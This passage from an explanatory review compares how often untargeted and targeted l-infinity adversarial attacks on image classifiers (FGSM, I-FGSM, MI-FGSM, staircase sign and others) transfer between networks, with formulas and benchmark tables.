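# Transferability of untargeted and targeted adversarial attacks on image classifiers under an l-infinity limit

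## Adversarial images and the two kinds of attack

An adversarial image is an ordinary picture with a small, deliberate change that makes an image classifier (a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list) give the wrong label. A person can still recognise what is in the altered picture. Neural networks, which nearly all modern image classifiers use, are vulnerable to such changes. Adversarial images also often transfer, meaning that an image built against one network causes an error in a second network that the attacker has never had access to.

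Untargeted attacks transfer far more often than targeted ones. An untargeted attack on a photograph of a dog succeeds if the classifier gives it any label except "dog". A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives it the label the attacker chose, such as "fire engine". Part of the difference in transfer follows from these definitions, and part comes from how neural networks behave. Separating these two parts requires some notation.

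### From pixels to a label

A digital colour picture is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A picture 224 pixels on a side, a common size in this field, has 150,528 of them. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe a classifier as a function with two stages. The first stage contains all the learned weights and turns the pixel values x into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits z₁, …, zₘ, where m is the number of classes. The second stage, the softmax function, turns logits into probabilities:

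pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₘ))

The probabilities each lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit.

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a picture logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "truck". The probabilities are about 88%, 12% and 0.6%. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change them, because only the differences between logits matter. The difference between two classes' logits is their margin. Here the margin between cat and dog is 2, which makes "cat" e², or about 7.4, times as probable as "dog". To change the answer, an attacker has to push the margin between the true class and some other class below zero. Probabilities can be a poor measure of how far the margin has to fall. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019)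 explains that a computer with limited decimal precision soon rounds the top probability to 1, after which it stays the same even if the largest logit keeps growing.

During training, an algorithm adjusts a network's weights to make a number called the loss small. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, write it as −Σ uᵢ log vᵢ, where v is the list of predicted probabilities and u is a list with 1 for the desired class and 0 everywhere else. The terms for all other classes are zero, so the loss is −log p, where p is the predicted probability of the desired class. In the example above, the loss is 0.13 if the desired class is "cat", 2.13 if it is "dog" and 5.13 if it is "truck".

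Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight rose slightly. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the image, which gives one number for every colour value. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in training, computes this gradient efficiently. An untargeted attacker then changes the pixels to raise −log p for the true label. A targeted attacker changes them to lower −log p for the target class, a wrong label chosen in advance. Both work under some limit on the size of the change. An l-infinity limit caps the change to any single colour value at a budget ε.

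### White-box access, black-box access and transfer

Nobody can compute this gradient without the network's weights. An attacker who has them has white-box access; an attacker who lacks them has only black-box access. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review and benchmark of more than a hundred methods, sort black-box attacks by what the attacker can observe. In a score-based attack the attacker submits pictures to the network and reads off its logits, and in a decision-based attack only its labels. In a transfer-based attack the attacker observes nothing at all. The attacker takes some other network, the source model, makes an adversarial image with its gradients, and then submits that image to the victim model. (Many papers call the source the "surrogate" or "substitute", and the victim the "target model", which has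 nothing to do with the target class.)

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Their method looked for the smallest change that would give a picture a chosen label, so the attack was targeted. In one display of altered pictures, AlexNet labelled every one an ostrich. But when they tested images made on one network on another, they counted any wrong label as an error. Most of this work used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with ten classes. In their hardest test, the two networks were trained on separate halves of the training data. Images made on the first network raised the second's error rate from 2.1% to 5.9%, and to 43% when the researchers enlarged the changes. Random noise of the larger size gave an error rate of 2.7%.

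Three years later, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, found that adversarial images also transfer between classifiers other than neural networks. A support vector machine mislabelled 91% of the digits that they had altered to mislead a logistic regression model. In the same year, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used transfer to attack a remote service. They sent it images, trained their own source model on the labels it returned, and used that model to make adversarial images. Their attack still needed to query the victim beforehand, which a purely transfer-based attack does not.

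These studies mainly measured transfer by how often a second network mislabeled an image, whatever the wrong label was. Liu and colleagues were the first to test whether an image made to receive a chosen label from one network would also receive it from another. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that images made with the methods then available almost never received the chosen label from the second network.

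### Two success rates

Take N test images. Image i has a true label yᵢ and, where the attack is targeted, a target class tᵢ that always differs from yᵢ. The attacker makes an altered version x′ᵢ on the source model, and the victim gives it the label V(x′ᵢ). Then:

untargeted success rate U = (number of images with V(x′ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) / N

targeted success rate T = (number of images with V(x′ᵢ) = tᵢ) / N

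Liu and colleagues call T the matching rate, and report U upside down, as the accuracy that the victim has left.

Some of the gap follows from the definitions of the two rates alone. Since the target class is never the true one, every image that counts towards T also counts towards U. For any fixed set of altered images, T therefore cannot exceed U, and the difference between them is the share of images that received a wrong label other than the target. With only two classes, there is only one wrong label, so the two rates are equal. With more classes, there are more wrong labels besides the target, which leaves more room for a gap.

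Suppose an attack causes errors without steering them toward any particular label, and the errors spread evenly over the m − 1 wrong labels. Then the targeted success rate T is U / (m − 1), where U is the untargeted success rate. An attack that always causes an error would hit a given target 11% of the time with ten classes, and about 0.1% of the time with 1,000 classes. A gap of that size between U and T would need no special explanation.

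Real errors are unevenly spread across the wrong classes. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial images of digits to fool a deep network, then tested them on a simple linear classifier. When both models made a mistake, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. If each had picked a wrong digit evenly and independently, they would have agreed about 11% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues also fed random noise to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Half of the network's confident answers were "frog" and none were "airplane". A bias like this would greatly help an attacker whose target was "frog" but not one whose target was "airplane".

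If an experimenter draws each target at random from the wrong labels, independently of the attack, the expected value of T is U / (m − 1), however lopsided the errors are, because lucky and unlucky draws average out. The figure of 0.1% is therefore a fair baseline for an undirected attack on ImageNet with random targets, but not with targets that people choose. Liu and colleagues picked theirs by hand to be far in meaning from the true label, and if errors tend to fall on similar-looking classes, an undirected attack would hit such targets less often.

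### What the definitions leave open

The inequality between T and U does not determine the size of the gap. A targeted attack steers the classifier toward the target class, and the definitions allow it to do this well enough that T comes close to U, so experiments are needed to measure the gap.

The inequality also does not settle which attack does better when each has its own images, because it compares two ways of scoring one set. In practice, experimenters make one set of images for the untargeted goal and another for the targeted goal, often with very different amounts of work. Wang and colleagues gave untargeted attacks 10 steps of optimisation and targeted attacks 300. The untargeted rate is still much higher for most methods and victims in their benchmark. But with one method, Learn to Transform, the victim Visformer gave the target class to 93.6% of the targeted images and a wrong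 label to only 88.0% of the untargeted images. This is consistent with the inequality, because the targeted images must have caused errors at least 93.6% of the time. The extra steps may well explain the higher rate.

With white-box access, an attacker can turn a targeted attack into an untargeted one by running it once for each wrong class and keeping the result that needed the smallest change. Carlini and Wagner therefore call untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful" than targeted ones. On the network under attack, the smallest change that yields some wrong label is never larger than the smallest change that yields a particular one. The argument does not carry over to transfer, because an attacker who cannot query the victim cannot know which of the 999 results to keep.

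Even for a single set of images, the inequality depends on both rates having the same denominator, which not every paper uses. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines a "fooling rate" that excludes images whose attack failed on the source model. Suppose the source model mislabels all 100 altered images, 10 of them as the target class. If the victim model mislabels 50 of the 100, the untargeted fooling rate is 50%. If it gives the target class to 8 of those 10, the targeted fooling rate is 80%. Measured over all 100 images, the rates are 50% and 8%.

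### Images the victim already mislabels

A second reason to be careful with U is that it counts images the victim would have mislabelled anyway as successes for the attacker. Carlini and Wagner note that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an attacker who will accept any wrong label need not change the other 20% of images at all.

The early transfer results include an example of a misleading untargeted success rate. Szegedy and colleagues tested a deliberately crude digit classifier that mislabelled 21.2% of its training images before any attack. Its error rate was 21.1% on images made to mislead a small neural network. The attack had not made this classifier less accurate, although 21.1% would look like respectable transfer if read as an untargeted success rate.

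Wang and colleagues' benchmark used an old and fairly weak attack to make images on the network ResNet-50, then tested them on other networks. Seven networks with ordinary training mislabelled between 7.5% and 36.5% of the images. A robust model, meaning one whose training had included adversarial images so that small changes would affect its output less, mislabelled 39.7%. Its errors were most likely on pictures that it gets wrong without any attack, since robust models usually lose some accuracy on ordinary pictures. A stronger attack raised its error rate only from 39.7% to 40.6%, but raised that of VGG-16, one of the ordinary networks, from 36.5% to 57.9%. The targeted success rates on the robust model also fit this explanation, at 0.3% or less for every method but one.

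Clean errors of this kind raise U and leave T almost unchanged, so they make the gap look wider than it is. Suppose a victim with 1,000 classes mislabels 20% of ordinary pictures, and an untargeted attack causes errors on half of the rest. If the first group stays mislabelled, U is 60%, though the attack succeeded on only 50% of the pictures the victim had labelled correctly. The same clean errors would add about 0.02 percentage points to T if the targets were random.

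The usual remedy is to test only on clean-correct images, those that every model in the comparison labels correctly before any attack. Liu and colleagues used 100 photographs that all five of their networks classified correctly, reasoning that transfer between two models means little for an image they cannot classify. Any wrong label after the attack is then a change from the right one. In their formal definition, Papernot and colleagues instead count an image when the victim's label changes. This excludes images that keep the same wrong label, but it also counts images whose wrong label the attack happens to correct.

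Success rates measured on clean-correct images may understate how often an attack would succeed on randomly chosen images. Images that five networks all label correctly are easier than average, and many of them are presumably further from a decision boundary than a typical image. The selection also depends on which models are compared. Adding one weak classifier shrinks the test set for all the others, and two papers that both use only clean-correct images can end up testing on quite different ones.

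## What an l-infinity limit allows an attacker to change

Attack success rates are only meaningful if there is a limit on how much the attacker may change the image. Without one, any attack could succeed by replacing a photograph of a dog with one of a fire engine. Most research on transfer uses an l-infinity limit. The limit is the same for untargeted and targeted attacks, so both search the same set of images, but far fewer of those images achieve the targeted attacker's goal.

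### The box of allowed images

Write the attacker's change as δ = x′ − x, a list with one number for each colour value. The l-infinity norm of this list is its largest entry, ignoring signs:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

Limiting the l-infinity norm to ε lets an attacker raise or lower each colour value by up to ε, independently of the others. If a picture had only two colour values, the allowed pictures would fill a square centred on the original, with sides of length 2ε. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the allowed pictures fill a box in 150,528 dimensions, one for each colour value.

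Colour values run from 0 to 255 in whole steps, or levels. With ε = 16/255, a value of 100 may move anywhere between 84 and 116. A value of 250 may only move between 234 and 255, because no value can exceed 255. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, combine both restrictions in one formula, with ε in levels:

Clip(x′ᵢ) = min{255, xᵢ + ε, max{0, xᵢ − ε, x′ᵢ}}

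If an attack changes a value from 100 to 120, the formula returns 116. If it changes a value from 250 to 262, the formula returns 255. Applying the formula to every colour value gives the allowed image closest to the one the attack produced. This is called projection, and it is simpler here than for most shapes because the limit on one colour value does not depend on the others.

The value of ε depends on the scale of the pixel values. A limit of 16 levels is ε = 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, about 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1, and about 0.125 on the scale from −1 to 1 that some attack code uses.

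Attacks compute with decimals, but ordinary image files store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number of levels. Saving the image rounds 105.3 to 105, and any change of less than half a level disappears. When ε is a whole number of levels, rounding cannot push a value past the limit, because both ends of the allowed range are whole numbers. With ε = 0.05 on the 0–1 scale, or 12.75 levels, a change of 12.6 would round to 13 and break the limit. Wang and colleagues point out that several studies test images in decimal form, and they recommend saving images as PNG or JPG files before testing. PNG keeps the rounded values exactly, but JPG compression alters them again and can push some past the limit.

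### Why attacks follow the sign of the gradient

The box has a corner for every combination of ups and downs, far too many to try. The gradient picks one out. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For a small change δ, the loss rises by approximately

g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

where n is the number of colour values. An untargeted attacker wants this sum to be as large as possible while every δᵢ stays between −ε and ε. Each term involves only one colour value, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. The largest possible value of gᵢδᵢ is ε|gᵢ|, which the attacker gets by setting δᵢ to ε where gᵢ is positive and to −ε where it is negative. The best change is therefore ε·sign(g), and the loss rises by

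ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁

The sum in brackets is the l1 norm of the gradient.

If three colour values have gradients 0.5, −0.2 and 0.01, and the budget is 2 levels, the best change is (2, −2, 2), which raises the loss by 1 + 0.4 + 0.02 = 1.42. A change proportional to the gradient, scaled up until its largest entry reaches 2 levels, would be (2, −0.8, 0.04) and would raise the loss by only 1.16. The third value hardly affects the loss, but the attacker can move it by the full 2 levels without reducing how far the other two can move.

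Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument to explain why tiny changes can have large effects. If the average size of a gradient entry is m, the sign step raises the loss by εmn, where n is the number of colour values, so the effect grows with n even though ε stays fixed. If each value instead moves up or down by ε at random, the effects mostly cancel and their expected sum is zero. When all gradient entries have the same size, the typical magnitude of that sum is about εm√n, which for 150,528 colour values is 388 times smaller than the effect of the sign step.

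For a linear classifier with two classes, the sign step is exactly the most damaging change the l-infinity limit allows. Goodfellow and colleagues tested such a classifier, which distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. Sign steps of a quarter of the brightness range raised the error rate to 99%. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so the sign step formula is reliable only near the original image.

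### FGSM, I-FGSM and momentum

The simplest attack takes the whole step at once. Goodfellow and colleagues called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Write J(x, k) for the loss −log p when k is the desired label, y for the true label and t for the target class. The updates are

untargeted: x′ = x + ε·sign(∇J(x, y))

targeted: x′ = x − ε·sign(∇J(x, t))

followed by clipping to the range from 0 to 255. The attacker computes one gradient, discards everything but the signs, and moves each colour value by the full budget. With only two classes the two updates give the same image, because any change that makes one label less probable makes the other more probable. With more classes they generally differ.

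Kurakin and colleagues replaced the single large step with many small ones, recomputing the gradient after each. Their method is now usually called I-FGSM, for "iterative". Starting from x₀ = x, it repeats

untargeted: xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α·sign(∇J(xₖ, y)))

targeted: xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ − α·sign(∇J(xₖ, t)))

where α is the step size. They set α to one level and took 20 steps for a budget of 16. A value that starts at 100 and has a positive sign at every untargeted step reaches 116 after 16 steps, and clipping holds it there for the other four. If the sign changes along the way, the value turns back.

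The targeted version of the attack used the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability as its target, because untargeted attacks on ImageNet can produce uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another.

The step size and the number of steps determine how much the clipping limits the changes. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, each step is 1.6 levels. The 10 untargeted steps add up to 16 levels, so a value can only just reach the side of the box. The 300 targeted steps add up to 480 levels, enough to cross the 32-level width of the box 15 times.

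Many papers call the iterative attack projected gradient descent, or PGD. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) treats the l-infinity version of PGD as equivalent to Kurakin and colleagues' method. Other papers, including *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (2020), use the name PGD only when the attack starts from a random point in the box. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a random start and also keeps the best image found at any step. Its algorithm switches between the untargeted and targeted attacks with a single number, +1 or −1.

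Taking several small steps fools the source model more reliably than taking one big step, but it does not always work better on a victim model. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) made untargeted adversarial images on Inception v3 and tested them on Inception v4. The one-step method, FGSM, fooled the source on 72.3% of images and the victim on 28.2%. The multi-step method, I-FGSM, fooled the source on all of them but the victim on only 22.8%. The researchers attribute this to I-FGSM greedily following the source model's gradient into a poor local maximum, a point from which no small step raises the loss further. Such points are often specific to the source model, they argue.

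Their remedy, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of past gradients, called the momentum, and steps by its sign:

gₖ₊₁ = μgₖ + ∇J(xₖ, y) / ‖∇J(xₖ, y)‖₁

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + α·sign(gₖ₊₁)

The total starts at zero, and μ sets how much of it is kept at each step. Dividing by the l1 norm prevents a step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the total. For a targeted attack, t replaces y and the second line has a minus sign. With μ = 0, the method reduces to I-FGSM.

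Suppose the gradient entries for one colour value, after the division, are 3, −1 and −1 (in some small unit) over three steps. I-FGSM moves the value up once and down twice. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 2 and 1, so MI-FGSM moves it up three times. On Inception v4, momentum raised the untargeted success rate from 22.8% to 48.8%. Dong and colleagues used this approach to win both the untargeted and targeted attack competitions at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference.

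### How the box compares with other limits

The main alternative is to measure the change by its l2 norm, or ordinary length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This length is greatest at the corners of the box, where every entry of δ is ε or −ε and the length is ε√n. For a 224×224 colour picture and a budget of 16/255, the maximum is 0.0627 × 388, or about 24.3 on the 0–1 scale. Dividing the length by √n gives the root-mean-square change per colour value, which therefore cannot exceed 16 levels.

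An l2 limit of 24.3 would allow every image that the l-infinity limit allows, and many others. For example, an attacker could turn a black patch of 14 by 14 pixels white, a change with an l2 length of about 24.2, and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. The l-infinity limit rules this out because no colour value can rise by more than 16 levels, so the attacker has to spread a change of that length thinly across the image.

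The choice of norm also determines the best step. Under an l2 limit, the best first-order change is proportional to the gradient, so the attacker makes the largest changes to the colour values that most affect the loss. The l2 versions of Dong and colleagues' attacks therefore replace sign(g) with g divided by its l2 norm.

### What sign steps lose

A sign step moves a colour value with a gradient of 0.01 as far as one with a gradient of 0.5. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks*, argue that this hurts transfer, especially for targeted attacks. Over 1,000 images, they measured an average cosine similarity of 0.64 between sign steps and the gradients they came from, where 1 means the two point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles.

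The objection is compatible with the derivation above, which showed that the sign step is the best change in the box for a single step that uses the whole budget, judged by the source model's gradient. In an iterative attack, the box limits only the total change, so each step can change some colour values more than others. An attacker who wants transfer also cares about the victim's loss, which the source model's gradient only approximates. Zhang and colleagues reason that a targeted image has to end up in the region of one particular class on both networks, so an error in direction is more likely to spoil it than an untargeted image.

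Zhang and colleagues' staircase method keeps the signs but weights them. At each step it sorts the colour values by the size of their gradient and divides them into K equal groups. The group with the smallest gradients gets a weight of 1/K, the next 3/K, and so on up to (2K − 1)/K. With K = 2, half of the values move by 0.5α and half by 1.5α. The average weight is always 1, so the average step size does not change. Zhang and colleagues used K = 64, which raised the cosine similarity to 0.84. They did not aim for 1 because they thought that following the source model's gradient too closely would make the attack less effective on the victim.

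With 64 groups and 20 steps of 0.8 levels, a colour value that stays in the lowest group moves by at most 0.25 levels, which rounds to zero when the attacker saves the image. A value that stays in the highest group and always moves in the same direction reaches the l-infinity limit in about half the steps.

The success rates below are averages over victim models, with ε = 16. DI-FGSM is a version of I-FGSM that randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient calculation.

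| Attack | Targeted, sign → staircase | Untargeted, sign → staircase |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 0.8% → 2.8% | 18.0% → 25.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 3.6% → 3.8% | 37.4% → 39.1% |
| DI-FGSM | 10.5% → 21.4% | 30.0% → 40.6% |

Whether sign steps hurt targeted attacks more than untargeted ones depends on whether gains are measured as ratios or in percentage points. For I-FGSM, the staircase multiplied the targeted rate by 3.5 and the untargeted rate by only 1.4, but the targeted rate rose by 2 percentage points and the untargeted rate by nearly 8. Ratios exaggerate improvements that start close to zero. For DI-FGSM, the targeted and untargeted rates rose by almost the same amount, 10.9 and 10.6 percentage points.

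The two columns also come from different experiments. Zhang and colleagues made each targeted image on three networks at once, in 20 steps, and tested it on a fourth, normally trained network. They made the untargeted images on Inception v3 alone, in 10 steps, and tested them on eight networks, three of which had been trained with adversarial images. So there is decent evidence that ignoring gradient size hurts both kinds of attack, but only weak evidence that it hurts targeted attacks more. A fair comparison would use the same source model, number of steps and test networks for both attacks. The staircase also improved untargeted attacks in a separate benchmark by Wang and colleagues, where it raised I-FGSM's average success rate from 27.7% to 31.4%, though that average includes the source model.

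### Visibility and the customary budgets

A change within the l-infinity limit can still be visible, because the norm depends only on the largest change to any colour value and not on how the changes are arranged. Brightening a whole photograph by 16 levels looks like a slightly longer exposure. Raising and lowering alternate pixels of a clear sky by 16 levels has the same l-infinity norm but produces a visible texture. Conversely, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is almost impossible to notice, but it changes colour values along sharp edges by far more than 16 levels.

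Most papers use budgets of 4, 8 or 16 levels. These allow the following changes to a 224×224 picture:

| Budget ε | Share of brightness range | A value of 100 may become | A value of 250 may become | l2 length at a corner (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1.6% | 96–104 | 246–254 | 6.1 |
| 8/255 | 3.1% | 92–108 | 242–255 | 12.2 |
| 16/255 | 6.3% | 84–116 | 234–255 | 24.3 |

Kurakin and colleagues tried budgets from 2 to 128 levels. They kept to 16 or less in their later experiments because they judged that people would see such changes only as slight noise, "if perceived at all". At much larger budgets, FGSM made the pictures unrecognisable even to people. Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, object that transfer attacks with a fixed budget often need a large one to work well, and that people may then see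 the change.

A limit of 16/255 may also inflate untargeted success. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that a change of this size can damage a picture enough to cause errors on many networks, even if those networks share no particular weakness. Such damage would rarely produce one chosen label, so it would widen the gap between untargeted and targeted success rates. The concern is reasonable, but when they used plain PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 at 16/255 to alter pictures that had been classified correctly, three other ordinary networks mislabelled an average of only 6.2% of the results. Noise of that size evidently does little by itself. More structured changes may do more damage, and it is harder to separate that damage from the effect of a shared weakness.

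They recommend 4/255 as the main test for untargeted attacks and 16/255 for targeted ones, because hardly any targeted image transfers at 4/255. Comparing results across these two settings makes the gap between untargeted and targeted transfer rates look smaller than it is under a common limit, because the targeted attack can change each pixel value by up to four times as much.

### Choosing a budget for each image

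Some pictures need less change than others to fool a classifier, so a fixed budget can make the changes to the easy ones more visible than necessary. Liu, Zhang and Zhang look for the smallest budget that is likely to work for each picture. They divide the networks they have access to into training models, whose gradients they use, and validation models, which stand in for the unknown victim. They start by attacking the training models with a budget of 4 levels. If the validation models' probability for the true label falls below a threshold, they stop. Otherwise they continue from the current image with a budget of 8 and repeat the test, increasing the budget to 12, 16 and finally 20 if necessary.

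In one comparison, a fixed-budget attack with momentum fooled the victim on 63.9% of images at its best setting. Choosing the budget for each image raised this to 69.4%. With each success scored as 1/ε, the average score rose from 0.115 to 0.136, which corresponds to a typical budget of 7.4 levels instead of 8.7. However, the threshold was selected by checking which images fooled the victim, so the attack was not purely transfer-based. The same researchers' entry in a 2021 contest avoids this problem, because contestants had no access to the defending models. It came first out of 1,559 teams, with human referees judging image quality.

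All of this concerns untargeted attacks. A targeted version would have to increase the budget until the validation models gave the target class a high probability. Targeted adversarial images rarely transfer at small budgets, so this version would presumably reach the largest budget for most images.

### Without the limit

Unrestricted attacks, which drop the l-infinity limit, can exploit weaknesses that bounded attacks cannot reach. Liu, Zhang and Zhang also tested an untargeted attack of this kind, which alters a picture's colours and textures while trying to preserve its content. One model trained to resist l-infinity changes labelled 80.3% of the original pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 78.7% under their bounded attack and to 47.8% under the unrestricted one. Dropping the limit does not help against every network. A large EfficientNet's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 86.0% under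 the unrestricted attack, but to 81.3% under the bounded one.

For targeted attacks, the limit also keeps the target class a wrong answer. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2026) places a second, less prominent object in the background of a picture and lets the attack alter both that object and the main subject. Targeted images transferred better when the added object had more of the target's features, and in one version the object belongs to the target class. A network that labels a picture of a dog with a fire engine behind it "fire engine" has named something that is in the picture. A 16-level limit leaves an attacker almost no room to add a recognisable object.

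## The size of the gap when both attacks are measured side by side

An ideal comparison would change only the attacker's goal and keep the images, source model, victim models and budget the same. Liu and colleagues came close to this in 2016, and others have since repeated the comparison with more networks and much stronger attacks. Untargeted attacks nearly always transfer better, but the difference ranges from a few percentage points to nearly 80, depending mainly on the attack and the budget.

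### Five networks in 2016

Liu and colleagues used three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. Each network served in turn as the source model with the other four as victims, giving 20 pairs. The untargeted and targeted attacks started from the same 100 photographs, all classified correctly before the attack, and used the same optimiser and learning rate. On the source model, every untargeted image received a wrong label and every targeted image received its target class.

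The victim models misclassified between 61% and 95% of the untargeted images, depending on the pair, and assigned the target class to between 0% and 4% of the targeted images. Averaged over the 20 pairs, the success rate was 80% for untargeted attacks and 1.6% for targeted ones. The figure for any single pair is rough, because with 100 photographs per pair, each photograph counts for one percentage point. But each average covers 2,000 tests, and the untargeted rate was at least 57 percentage points higher in every pair.

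Liu and colleagues also recorded each victim's five highest-scoring classes. The target class was among them for only 4.4% of the targeted images, so the targeted attack rarely came close when it failed. The true label had dropped out of the top five for 58% of the untargeted images. The gap therefore remains very large even under top-five scoring, which makes the untargeted attack harder and the targeted attack easier.

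These results do not come from an l-infinity attack. The root-mean-square change was about 23 levels, too large for a 16-level l-infinity limit. The study's closest l-infinity comparison is an untargeted one-step attack that follows the sign of the gradient, with a budget of slightly more than 23 levels. It fooled the victim models nearly three quarters of the time.

The untargeted attack transferred much better when the change to the image was larger. Images with a root-mean-square change of only 1.2 to 1.6 levels always fooled the source model but fooled the victims just 8% of the time, compared with 80% at 23 levels. For the targeted attack, Liu and colleagues increased the change from 23 levels to 31, but the average success rate stayed at about 1.5%, so the targeted images were not failing to transfer because the change was too small.

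### Eighteen networks in 2018

Five networks, three of them ResNets, are a narrow sample. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested 18 ImageNet networks from seven families, from AlexNet (2012) to NASNet (2017). Using each network as a source against all the others gave 306 pairs. They found untargeted transfer "significantly higher" than targeted transfer for one-step FGSM, for iterative I-FGSM and for an attack that limits the total change to the image instead of the largest change to any single pixel value.

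Two design choices strengthen this finding. Su and colleagues counted a targeted attack as successful if the target class appeared anywhere in the victim's top five predictions. They also tested I-FGSM with large budgets of 0.1 to 0.3, or about 26 to 77 levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the gap persists well above the usual limit of 16 levels.

A third feature has the opposite effect. When Su and colleagues made adversarial images on a network, they excluded photographs that the network misclassified, but they apparently kept those that only the victim misclassified. The victim's own mistakes would then count as successful untargeted attacks. Their smallest MobileNet labels only 41.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so when it is the victim, the untargeted rate would include many of these mistakes.

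A low targeted success rate for FGSM on other models is no evidence about transfer, because the attack rarely reached the target class even on the source model. It did so less than 3% of the time at every budget, and the rate fell as the budget grew. Liu and colleagues had found much the same with their one-step attacks.

Architecture affected how well both kinds of attack transferred. The two VGG networks were the best sources for both untargeted and targeted attacks. Untargeted I-FGSM images transferred almost perfectly between DenseNets of different depths, among ResNets, and between the two VGGs, but often transferred much less well to other families. Transfer could also depend on direction. Images made on VGG-16 transferred well to Inception v2, but images made on Inception v2 transferred poorly to VGG.

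### Newer attacks, each used for both goals

Attacks have improved a lot since then. The 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues has separate tables for untargeted and targeted attacks, both at a budget of 16/255. Five methods that compute gradients on altered versions of the image or the network appear in both, with a ResNet-50 as the source. All five were originally untargeted. STM changes the image's style, BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of it, DeCoWA warps it, L2T learns which transformations to combine at each step, and OPS adds random perturbations to a set of transformations. ILPD and BFA, which work on the network's internal features, also appear in both. But even the source model assigned the target class to fewer than a quarter of their images, so their low targeted success rates are weak evidence about transfer.

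Each cell below gives the untargeted success rate followed by the targeted one. VGG-16 is an older convolutional network, while ViT and Visformer are vision transformers, a newer design. The last column averages all seven victim models with ordinary training.

| Method | VGG-16 | ViT | Visformer | Seven ordinary victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STM | 90.2% / 14.9% | 56.7% / 3.4% | 80.3% / 28.2% | 79.3% / 15.1% |
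| BSR | 96.8% / 27.2% | 54.3% / 4.4% | 89.3% / 55.8% | 84.5% / 27.0% |
| DeCoWA | 98.7% / 20.7% | 59.8% / 7.2% | 82.6% / 58.3% | 81.8% / 25.9% |
| OPS | 98.8% / 19.7% | 90.6% / 13.0% | 97.1% / 34.3% | 96.5% / 23.7% |
| L2T | 95.1% / 80.5% | 63.2% / 41.5% | 88.0% / 93.6% | 85.5% / 77.6% |

For the first four methods, the average gap is between 56 and 73 percentage points. Mistakes the victim models would have made without an attack cannot explain much of this gap. On ViT, for instance, plain I-FGSM had an untargeted success rate of only 7.5%, so the model's ordinary error rate on these images is unlikely to be much higher, whereas DeCoWA's gap on ViT is 53 points.

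L2T is the exception, with an average gap of only 8 points and a reversal on Visformer. Its untargeted rate is almost the same as BSR's, yet it reaches the target class nearly three times as often. The size of the gap therefore depends on the attack as well as on the pair of networks. However, this result comes from a single benchmark, and L2T differs so much from the other methods that a replication would be useful.

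Defences can also restore the gap. With NRP, which tries to remove the adversarial change from an image before classification, the classifier mislabelled 80.2% of the untargeted L2T images but assigned the target class to only 2.7% of the targeted ones. With HGD, another cleaning defence, the rates were 85.5% and 86.8%, so the targeted rate was again slightly higher.

#### Ten steps against three hundred

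The targeted attacks ran for 300 steps and the untargeted ones for 10, which affects every cell in the table. With 10 steps, the targeted rates would presumably be lower and the gaps wider. It is harder to predict how 300 steps would change the untargeted rates. Su and colleagues found that untargeted I-FGSM images transferred better with fewer steps, but this may not hold for methods that keep altering the picture.

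The benchmark compares untargeted and targeted attacks, each at its usual settings. This is useful for judging what an attacker can achieve in practice, but it cannot isolate the effect of the attack's goal. The extra steps cannot fully explain L2T's small gap, because the other four methods had them too.

#### The odd figures for OPS

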